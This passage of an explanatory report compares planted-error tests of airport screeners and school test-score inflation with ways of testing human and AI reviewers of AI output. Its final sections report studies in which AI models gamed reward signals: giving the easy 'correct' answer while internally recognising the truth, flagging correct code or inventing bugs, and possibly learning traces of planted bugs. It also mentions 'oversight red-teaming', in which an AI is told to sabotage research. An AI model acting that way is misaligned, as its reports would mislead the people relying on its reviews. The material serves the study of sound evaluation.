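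The employer should compare changes in the two measures, not their levels. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of covert test items, which may only mean that the covert tests were harder. A gap that stays at ten points for years is not a concern, but a gap that grows from two points to thirteen needs an explanation.

Even comparing changes in the two measures can mislead if they start far apart. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warn that such comparisons in schools often depend on the choice of pass mark or scale. Percentages cause a similar problem. In the simple signal detection model, an improvement in ability that raises one catch rate from 80% to 92% would raise others from 78% to 91%, from 40% to 62%, or from 95% to just under 99%. The two measures are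 easiest to compare if the independent tests are about as hard as the planted items.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose the catch rate rises from 80% to 92% over a year, while the independent check moves from 78% to 79%. If the reviewers had improved at finding errors in general, the check should have risen to about 91%. A rising catch rate with a flat check is the main sign that the score has stopped tracking detection of real errors.

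But the check may look flat only because it is too small to register a rise. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, the employer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

tests in each period. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 79% to 89%, n is about 210.

The next table shows what an employer could conclude from checks of different sizes. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true change when the measured change is from 78% to 79%.

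| Independent tests in each period | Smallest rise from 79% it would probably detect | Range for the true change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 points | −15 to +17 points |
| 210 | 10 points | −7 to +9 points |
| 940 | 5 points | −3 to +5 points |

With 50 tests, the employer can't rule out that reviewers improved as much as their scores suggest. With 210, it can rule out the expected 13-point rise but not a real improvement of 5 points. It can then say that detection rose by less than the score, but not that detection didn't rise at all.

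Few sites can run 210 tests in each period. When TSA ran about 15 covert tests a year at the average airport, one airport would have needed 14 years to run enough for a single period. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study ran about 300 a year and could have run enough in under nine months. If an outsider needs two hours to write and hide each bug for a software team, 210 bugs would take 420 hours.

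Small sites can pool their tests. Fourteen airports with 15 tests each would reach 210 in a year, and using the same airports in both years would keep lasting differences between them from affecting the comparison. However, the pooled result applies only to the scheme as a whole. If scores had become meaningless at only three of the fourteen airports, the average might barely change. GAO likewise cautioned in a 2005 review that TSA's covert tests could not on their own measure the performance of any one airport or screener.

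### Cheaper evidence

An employer can also hide audit items among the ordinary planted ones. Ho and Polikoff describe a similar proposal by Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin for school tests. One type would test material that the usual questions neglect, and the other would test familiar material in an unfamiliar format. At an airport, the first might be a kind of weapon missing from the image library, and the second a familiar pistol taken apart.

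TIP has much more room for audit items than school tests have for extra questions. If 20 screeners each see 58 planted images a month and one in ten is an audit item, the airport collects 116 audit results a month and passes 210 within two months. It should leave these results out of the screeners' scores. Audit items can show that screeners have memorised the library, but not that they have learned to spot badly inserted images, because the same software inserts the audit items. The airport still needs some tests with real objects to check for the second problem.

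Errors discovered after review help show how well reviewers detect real ones. Suppose reviewers find 60 real bugs in the spring, and users report 20 more within 90 days of the code passing review. The reviewers found at most 60 of 80, or 75%, since other bugs may still be hidden. If they find 60 in the autumn and users report 30 over the same period after review, the figure drops to 67%. A drop like that while the catch rate for planted errors is rising would be a warning sign that the score no longer tracks detection of real errors.

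The team should give each batch of code the full 90 days, or recent work will look better only because its bugs have had less time to appear. It also needs to allow for changes in the number of users, because more users find more bugs. If managers punish reviewers for these bugs, colleagues may stop reporting them.

Where real errors are common, an employer can recheck a sample of what reviewers passed. If 5% of labels are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, about 1% of the labels they pass are wrong, and rechecking 2,000 passed labels should find about 20 wrong ones. This wouldn't work for baggage screening, where almost every passed bag is harmless.

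### When the catch rate rises and the check stays flat

Several things besides gaming can produce this pattern. The planted items may have become easier to spot, or the testers may have become better at hiding things. Experienced reviewers may have left, and their replacements may have trained on the planted items. Reviewers may also have improved at the X-ray screen while the staff who search bags got worse. The worse bag searches would show up in an airport's covert tests but not in its TIP scores.

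When an employer buys a new image library, it can set up a way to test whether screeners are just learning the images. It splits the images at random into two halves of about equal difficulty, uses one from the start and keeps the other unused. If screeners catch 92% of the first half after a year but only 80% of the second, they have mostly learned the images. If they catch 92% of both, the employer should check the false alarm rate, possible leaks and artifacts that the two halves share.

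Checking which items account for the gain also helps. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored a version of this for schools by looking at which questions became easier or harder relative to the rest. If most of an airport's improvement comes from planted guns at odd angles in trays, screeners are probably using the angle to spot them.

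Anyone who investigates a suspicious gap may find a reason for it just because they are looking for one. To guard against this, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a study comparing state and national school tests, mixed cases where the two trends differed widely with cases where they were close. The researchers searched the records of all the cases for changes to the test without knowing which were which. They found a few changes, all in cases with wide gaps. An airport authority could likewise have its investigators examine sites with and without a gap, without telling them which are which.

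### What covert tests of American screeners have found

The inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security ran undercover tests of airport checkpoints in 2015 and 2017. The detection rates are classified, and the public findings are brief. According to GAO's summary, the 2015 tests found vulnerabilities in checkpoint screening, and the 2017 tests found deficiencies in screeners' performance.

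The figures usually quoted come from leaks. ABC News reported in June 2015 that testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. In November 2017 it reported a failure rate of around 80% in newer tests. The 2015 result implies a true failure rate of roughly 88% to 99%, so bad luck can't explain it. The lower rate in 2017 is weak evidence of improvement unless the two rounds were equally difficult, and nobody has published enough to tell whether they were.

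These results alarmed Congress, but they aren't evidence that screeners had gamed their TIP scores. Showing that would require TIP scores and comparable covert-test results from at least two periods, and TSA publishes neither.

Screeners were failing covert tests long before planted images could have distorted their work. GAO reported in 2000 that detection had declined as testers used more realistic objects, and most of that decline came before the FAA introduced TIP in late 1999. The difficulty of a test can by itself change the detection rate a lot. Screeners at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied found 79% of hidden items, while the leaked American figure for 2015 implies about 4%, and the tests probably differed far more than the screeners did.

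A checkpoint can also fail a covert test at a step that TIP doesn't measure. In one of the 2015 tests, according to ABC News, a tester set off an alarm, and the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Better skill with X-ray images would not have helped. A checkpoint can also fail because a body scanner misses something or because screeners correctly follow a faulty procedure.

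TSA's testers had to attribute each screener's failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not giving a procedure enough importance, but this hasn't established why screeners failed. GAO watched testers choose one of these causes by default after ruling out the other two, and a government evaluation in 2017 found that testers were unclear about what the categories meant. It would be more useful to record what the screener did, such as whether she stopped the belt to look at the bag.

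GAO's 2019 review also showed that TSA could run a sound independent check. It found the 2016 and 2017 test results from TSA's inspection office generally consistent with good practice, unlike the results of tests that airports ran on themselves. In one scenario, the office ran 280 tests of whether bombs in carry-on bags could get through larger airports. Repeating that scenario a year later would probably have revealed any change of 12 points or more. If TSA compared that change with the change in TIP scores at the same airports, it would have the evidence missing from the public record.

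### Kentucky's two tests

Screening scores are mostly secret, so the best-measured comparison comes from schools. In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools based on their pupils' results on a state test called KIRIS, and scores rose quickly. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results*, a 1998 RAND study by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether the gains reflected real learning.

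Koretz and Barron compared the state test scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with no direct consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. From 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but didn't rise at all on the NAEP. The state gain would put an average pupil ahead of 77% of those tested in 1992.

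Koretz later said the national assessment had shown the state gains to be "bogus" (quoted in Bluegrass Policy Blog, *Testing Expert Slams Former Kentucky Test Gains as "Bogus"*, 2008). He chose Kentucky as his example because its test closely resembled the national one, so a difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Teachers also credited their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, 1996).

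Kentucky's reading results on the national test rose later, between 1994 and 1998. Researchers disputed that gain because the state had left some pupils with disabilities out of the test. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that a second analysis supported the gain. An independent check can also be distorted if the people it covers change, as could happen if an airport stopped testing its night shift.

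Kentucky is an extreme case, but not the only one. Ho and Polikoff report that from 2005 to 2009, New York's eighth-grade mathematics scores rose by over half a standard deviation on the state test but by less than a tenth of one on the national test. The usual gap across the country is much smaller. reardon and colleagues estimate that from 2009 to 2024, gains on state tests exceeded gains on the national test by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. After allowing for measurement error, state and national trends correlated at between 0.74 and 0.83, so the state scores still gave a fairly good idea of which states were improving faster.

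Part of that gap may be harmless. Koretz and Hamilton (2003) note that even real gains on one test won't fully carry over to another, because the two tests serve different purposes. They conclude that simply comparing trends is useful only when the disparity is very large. The disparity in Kentucky's early reading results was large enough, but if the catch rate rises by five points while the check rises by three, the gap is too small for the comparison to be useful.

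The comparison applies only partly to screening. Teachers see what earlier tests covered and have months to drill it, much as screeners get to know a small image library. But pupils always know when they are taking a test, whereas a screener can't save her effort for the bag with the planted gun unless an artifact or a leak reveals it. Pupils may also try less hard on a national test that doesn't count, which could make their progress look smaller, while a screener in a well-run covert test thinks she is doing her ordinary job. The Kentucky results show that a high-stakes score can rise steeply without much real improvement and that a second test can reveal this, but they don't indicate how large the effect would be at an airport.

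### When to replace items, lower the stakes or stop

Before the first results arrive, the employer should decide who will act on them and what would trigger action. Starting in 2015, TSA's inspection office submitted nine weaknesses found in its tests to an agency-wide process for fixing them. GAO reported that the process had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018, and that deciding which office was responsible sometimes took up to seven months.

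Replacing planted items is easier than the other remedies, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. An airport should replace them when the average catch rate nears 90%, when screeners do clearly better on old images than on new ones of similar difficulty, or when the gains come mostly from items with an artifact. In the example, the rise to 92% justifies replacing the items, whatever the independent check shows.

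Lowering the stakes requires stronger evidence, because reviewers may put in less effort if nothing depends on the score. It makes sense when the check is large enough to rule out a rise in real-error detection like the one in the catch rate, the employer has looked for innocent explanations, and the two measures still diverge after another period with new, more realistic items. The employer can then drop the bonus or the threat to people's jobs and keep the feedback and training. Ho and Polikoff call reducing the stakes, or diluting them with other measures, the most straightforward of Koretz's proposed policy solutions. If the employer first drops the bonus at a random half of its sites, it can also find out whether the bonus caused the divergence.

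An inflated score may still rank reviewers correctly if everyone's score has risen by a similar amount. The employer shouldn't cite the higher average as evidence of better security, but it can use the scores to decide who needs help.

To test whether the ranking still holds, the employer can rank its reviewers by catch rate and compare how the top and bottom halves do on the independent check. If the relationship that Buser and colleagues found applies, the top half should find about 84% of the items and the bottom half about 74%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 260 tests in each half. If a check this large shows little or no difference, the employer should stop using the score to appraise individuals. It should also stop if results on the check fall while the catch rate rises and no innocent explanation fits, since reviewers may be neglecting real errors to catch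 planted ones.

Many employers will never manage 520 independent tests. They can still plant items to keep reviewers alert and give them practice, and a run of low scores is a fair reason to watch someone at work. But they can't tell whether the score still reflects detection of real errors, so they shouldn't use it to decide anyone's pay or job.

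## Judging the review of AI output by planted errors

Researchers have used planted errors in experiments to test people paid to compare AI answers, employees who check AI-written work, and AI models trained to find mistakes. But no employer is publicly known to plant errors in the AI-written work its staff check and then use their scores in appraisals.

### Paying people to compare AI answers

AI companies pay people to choose the better of two answers and train models on those choices. Many of these comparisons have no agreed answer, so a worker who disagrees with most others may be careless or may just have different preferences. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to pay for careful work in this situation.

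In their scheme, every worker gets a base payment, and those who do well enough on hidden gold questions also get a bonus. One version of their model assumes that a worker thinks about a share θ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If every careful person would give the same answer to a gold question, the worker gets it right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2. The company estimates θ from her gold answers and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

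The table applies this model to a company that pays the bonus only to workers who get every gold question right.

| Worker | Passes 2 gold questions | Passes 10 gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 25% | 0.1% |
| Thinks about half the questions | 56% | 6% |
| Thinks about all of them, and the answers are certain | 100% | 100% |
| Thinks about all of them, but careful people agree only 90% of the time | 81% | 35% |

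If the answers to the gold questions are uncertain, most careful workers would miss a strict pass mark and lose their bonus. Liu and colleagues therefore want gold questions with certain answers. They also want the gold questions to look like the ordinary ones, since workers might otherwise be careful only with the gold questions.

To find such questions, they use a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They pick the ordinary questions where the model is most confident, and experts can then check the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, its predictions matched the recorded human choice for more than 90% of the tenth of questions where the model was most confident.

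A worker who pastes every question into a chatbot will probably do well on gold questions that another AI model found easy. A company that wants human judgement should therefore add some gold questions that experts can answer but chatbots tend to get wrong.

Adding gold questions also helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because a worker who knows the test is accurate can relax until she is only just above the pass mark, where luck still affects the result. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut it by a little more than half. If her effort stayed safely above the mark, the risk of wrongly denying her the bonus would shrink exponentially with n.

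They tested their gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer of two AI answers in nine tasks, two of which were gold questions. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The gold questions looked ordinary to half of the participants, while the rest saw the same questions with a sentence identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to pick.

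| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced themselves | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying careful workers. The two gaps differ in that direction, but by only four points, and with so few people and tasks the standard error of that difference is at least five. They also suggest that such questions may encourage more careful work, but the experiment tested only how well gold questions sort workers. It offered everybody the same bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus changed how they worked.

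### How much AI-written work people have to check

The best figures on review load come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before the company adopts them.

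| | Before the order to double output | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

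The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that this measure misses many defects. A reversal also requires somebody to notice the problem. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it. Planted bugs could help an employer tell which.

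This company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use, but others report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 1,000 lines.

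AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce maintainers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. After adoption, maintainers had about 14% more comments to go through per pull request and reviewed 10% more pull requests.

### Planting errors in the work that employees check

Researchers have put errors into AI output to study the people who check it. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which researchers highlighted parts of an AI-written text that deserved a second look. They deliberately left some errors unhighlighted to measure when highlighting helps people catch mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers made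 the AI's first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong to see whether early impressions of its reliability mattered.

People may treat the same error differently depending on who they think made it. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. An employer that wants to know how well staff check AI output should therefore plant errors in work the staff believe an AI produced, because errors planted in a colleague's work could make them look more careful with AI output than they are.

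The closest thing to official encouragement for planting errors is guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" exercises, which deliberately give reviewers misleading information, as one option for testing people who review AI decisions. The guidance doesn't require these exercises or mention using the results in appraisals.

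Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose audits with a stricter consequence and no planted errors. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without an AI's help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal by Chan and others for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company tells an AI to sabotage its research and sees whether its checks catch the attempt. This is closer to planting errors, but it mainly tests automated checks. Neither proposal has published results.

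Reviewers may check AI output more carefully if their employer pays attention to errors. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), researchers found that service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes a similar warning that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. Planted errors would give managers a way to monitor reviewers' work, but managers could also recheck a sample of finished work.

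The case for planting errors depends partly on how often AI output is wrong. When errors are common, reviewers meet enough real ones to stay alert. As AI output improves, reviewing it becomes more like baggage screening, where real threats are rare.

A planted bug that a reviewer misses could end up in the company's product, whereas a planted gun exists only on the screen. The software that plants the bug would have to block the change after approval and remove the bug. The reviewer could infer from the late block that she had just been tested, so the system should sometimes delay harmless changes too.

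### How OpenAI trained a model on inserted bugs

A score can have more direct consequences for a model than for a person, because an AI company can use the score as the reward in training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT.

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. To make the bugs harder to find, they also asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. The instructions told contractors to favour accurate critiques and mark down trivial complaints,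 so the reward depended on more than the share of bugs caught.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors spent about fifty minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Training on inserted bugs also seems to have helped with natural ones, since models trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse on both kinds in automated tests.

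The set of natural bugs, like airport records of detected threats, contained only what people had already caught, so it probably left out the errors they find hardest to spot. McAleese and colleagues found that these bugs were usually easier for humans to spot than the inserted ones, and less severe.

To test CriticGPT on errors that nobody had planted, OpenAI researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. CriticGPT could therefore help people find errors that the first contractor had missed, though most of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

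CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the real bug but also contained more false or trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing how strongly the system favoured longer critiques, just as a screener can change her threshold for flagging. They didn't know which balance was best. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than the model did alone and caught a similar number of bugs.

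The researchers also checked for artifacts by training other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with model size. The bugs therefore contained some trace of having been planted, which a more capable reviewer might learn to use.

### Whether planted bugs can stand in for real ones

Later research has found mixed evidence on how well planted bugs work as a test. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared planted and real bugs in the same 42 hardware designs, using twelve AI reviewers. The planted bugs were small changes, such as a swapped operator, while the real ones were mistakes AI models made when trying to write the design correctly. The reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (2%) and 28 of 504 real ones (6%).

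*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a far larger gap with AI reviewers of ordinary software. Their F1 score was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bugs found with the share of flags that are correct. Part of this drop may come from the surrounding code, since the reviewers also did much worse on large changes. *RTLReviewBench* is better evidence about the bugs themselves because it held the design constant. Both results resemble the airport finding that planted threats are easier to catch than the items in covert tests.

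Planted bugs can also be faulty. *RTLReviewBench* also includes a set of bugs from an AI model trained to produce them, and most reviewers at first seemed to miss between 30% and 50% of these. All the apparent misses came from three faulty items involving simulated time delays. On the remaining items, nine of the twelve reviewers missed nothing. An employer should therefore check its planted items before concluding that a reviewer has a blind spot.

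Planted bugs can still be useful for training even when they make an easy test, but their realism and variety matter:

- Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, asked AI agents to add features to software and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. Models trained on 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 bugs from other collections.
- *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) makes realistic bugs by training a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into faulty code.
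- *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier research in which a small set of synthetic bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones beat a larger unfiltered set. In another test, training on the full synthetic set made a model worse.
- *BuggyMLE* (2026) found that a model trained on planted bugs of every difficulty became better at repairing ordinary software. Models trained only on easy bugs or only on hard ones did worse than the model they started from.

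The *BuggyMLE* result resembles Becker and colleagues' finding that people who practised on one planted target got no better at finding another. But most of this evidence comes from models that repair software already known to be faulty, whereas a reviewer also has to recognise when nothing is wrong.

### When rewards for catching bugs produce false alarms

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small AI models to judge short programs, half of which contained a planted bug. A model received a fixed reward, b, for calling a program correct, whether or not it was. It could instead call the program buggy and give an input meant to make it fail, which earned a reward, r, if the input exposed a bug and nothing otherwise.

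On a buggy program, reporting the bug earns pr on average, where p is how often the model's evidence holds up, and calling the program correct earns b. The balance between the two rewards therefore depends on the ratio pr/b. When this ratio was 0.95, just below 1, both models learned to call nearly every program correct. The next table shows how they treated correct programs when catching bugs earned more.

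| Training | First model: correct programs it called correct | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with rewards | 80% | 74% |
| Ratio of 2 | 79% | 78% |
| Ratio of 3 | 45% | 52% |
| Ratio of 1.25, buggy programs only | 0% | Not tested |

At a ratio of 3, the models flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, but also about half of the correct ones. A developer who looked only at the results for buggy programs would think the training had worked well.

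Flagging a correct program never earned anything in this experiment, so a model that could tell buggy programs from correct ones would have had no incentive to do it. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have gained by flagging everything once the ratio passed 2, because half the programs were buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the spillover to training, where each adjustment that makes a model more likely to flag buggy programs also makes it more likely to flag similar correct ones. People in Madhavan and colleagues' experiment who earned points mainly for hits likewise kept flagging too much after the points stopped.

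The last row of the table shows why a developer must include correct programs in training. When training included none, the share of correct programs that one model called correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 training steps. Bottman and Oblomkov trained each model only once under each of these conditions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the falls are large.

Others have tried to discourage invented bugs directly. *PreciseCoder* (2026) found that models rewarded only when the repaired program passes its tests learn to change more code and wrongly identify bugs in correct code. Adding a reward for small, verified edits cut the average change from 7–15 lines to 3, with about as many programs passing. An experiment in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) also supports penalising code-checking models for rejecting correct work.

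Even reviewers that miss few errors often raise false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench*, the AI reviewers rejected about 22% of correct designs. Suppose they review 1,000 designs, 50 of which contain a real bug. At the rates in that study, they would reject 47 of the buggy designs and 209 of the correct ones, so only 18% of their rejections would be justified.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with a later code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the company preferred to miss some bugs rather than lose developers' trust through false alarms. Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is useful for judging whether the comments are worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many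 bugs the reviewer missed, and a reviewer could raise it by commenting only on obvious problems.

### What carries over from airport screening

Measuring a single reviewer is mostly no longer difficult when the reviewer is an AI model. A human screener may need years to see enough planted threats for a reliable score, but a company can quickly test a model on 10,000 planted bugs. At a catch rate of 80%, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points. The company can also retrain the model without harming anyone's morale or livelihood.

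A precise score can still be misleading. A larger test doesn't remove artifacts, and it can't reveal a blind spot for a kind of bug that nobody planted. Such a blind spot may do more damage than one screener's weakness, because every copy of a model is likely to miss the same bug, while different screeners tend to miss different things.

Models may be more prone than people to look for signs that a bug was planted, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. Many airport screeners want to stop real weapons as well as do well on the tests. A developer therefore has more reason than an airport to pair each planted bug with a harmless change made in the same style.

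A developer can easily keep some planted bugs out of a model's training and use them to test it as a reviewer. But if the developer tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on them, its score will somewhat overstate how well it detects bugs, because the score was used to select it. The developer then needs fresh bugs, preferably from other people, to measure real detection.

Developers can also change the reward while keeping the planted items the same, as Bottman and Oblomkov in effect did. This experiment is missing from airport research. A company can repeat the experiment before it deploys a reviewer, whereas an airport would need months of covert tests.

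When a model stops reporting errors, a developer may be able to tell whether it still recognises them. Bottman and Oblomkov examined this in models that had learned to give the easy answer to logic puzzles whether or not it was true. Using the models' internal activity, a simple classifier could still separate the puzzles where that answer was true from those where it was false. More practice at spotting the difference would not have helped these models, because the problem was what the reward encouraged them to report. A supervisor who sees a screener miss a planted gun has no comparable way to find out whether the screener noticed it.
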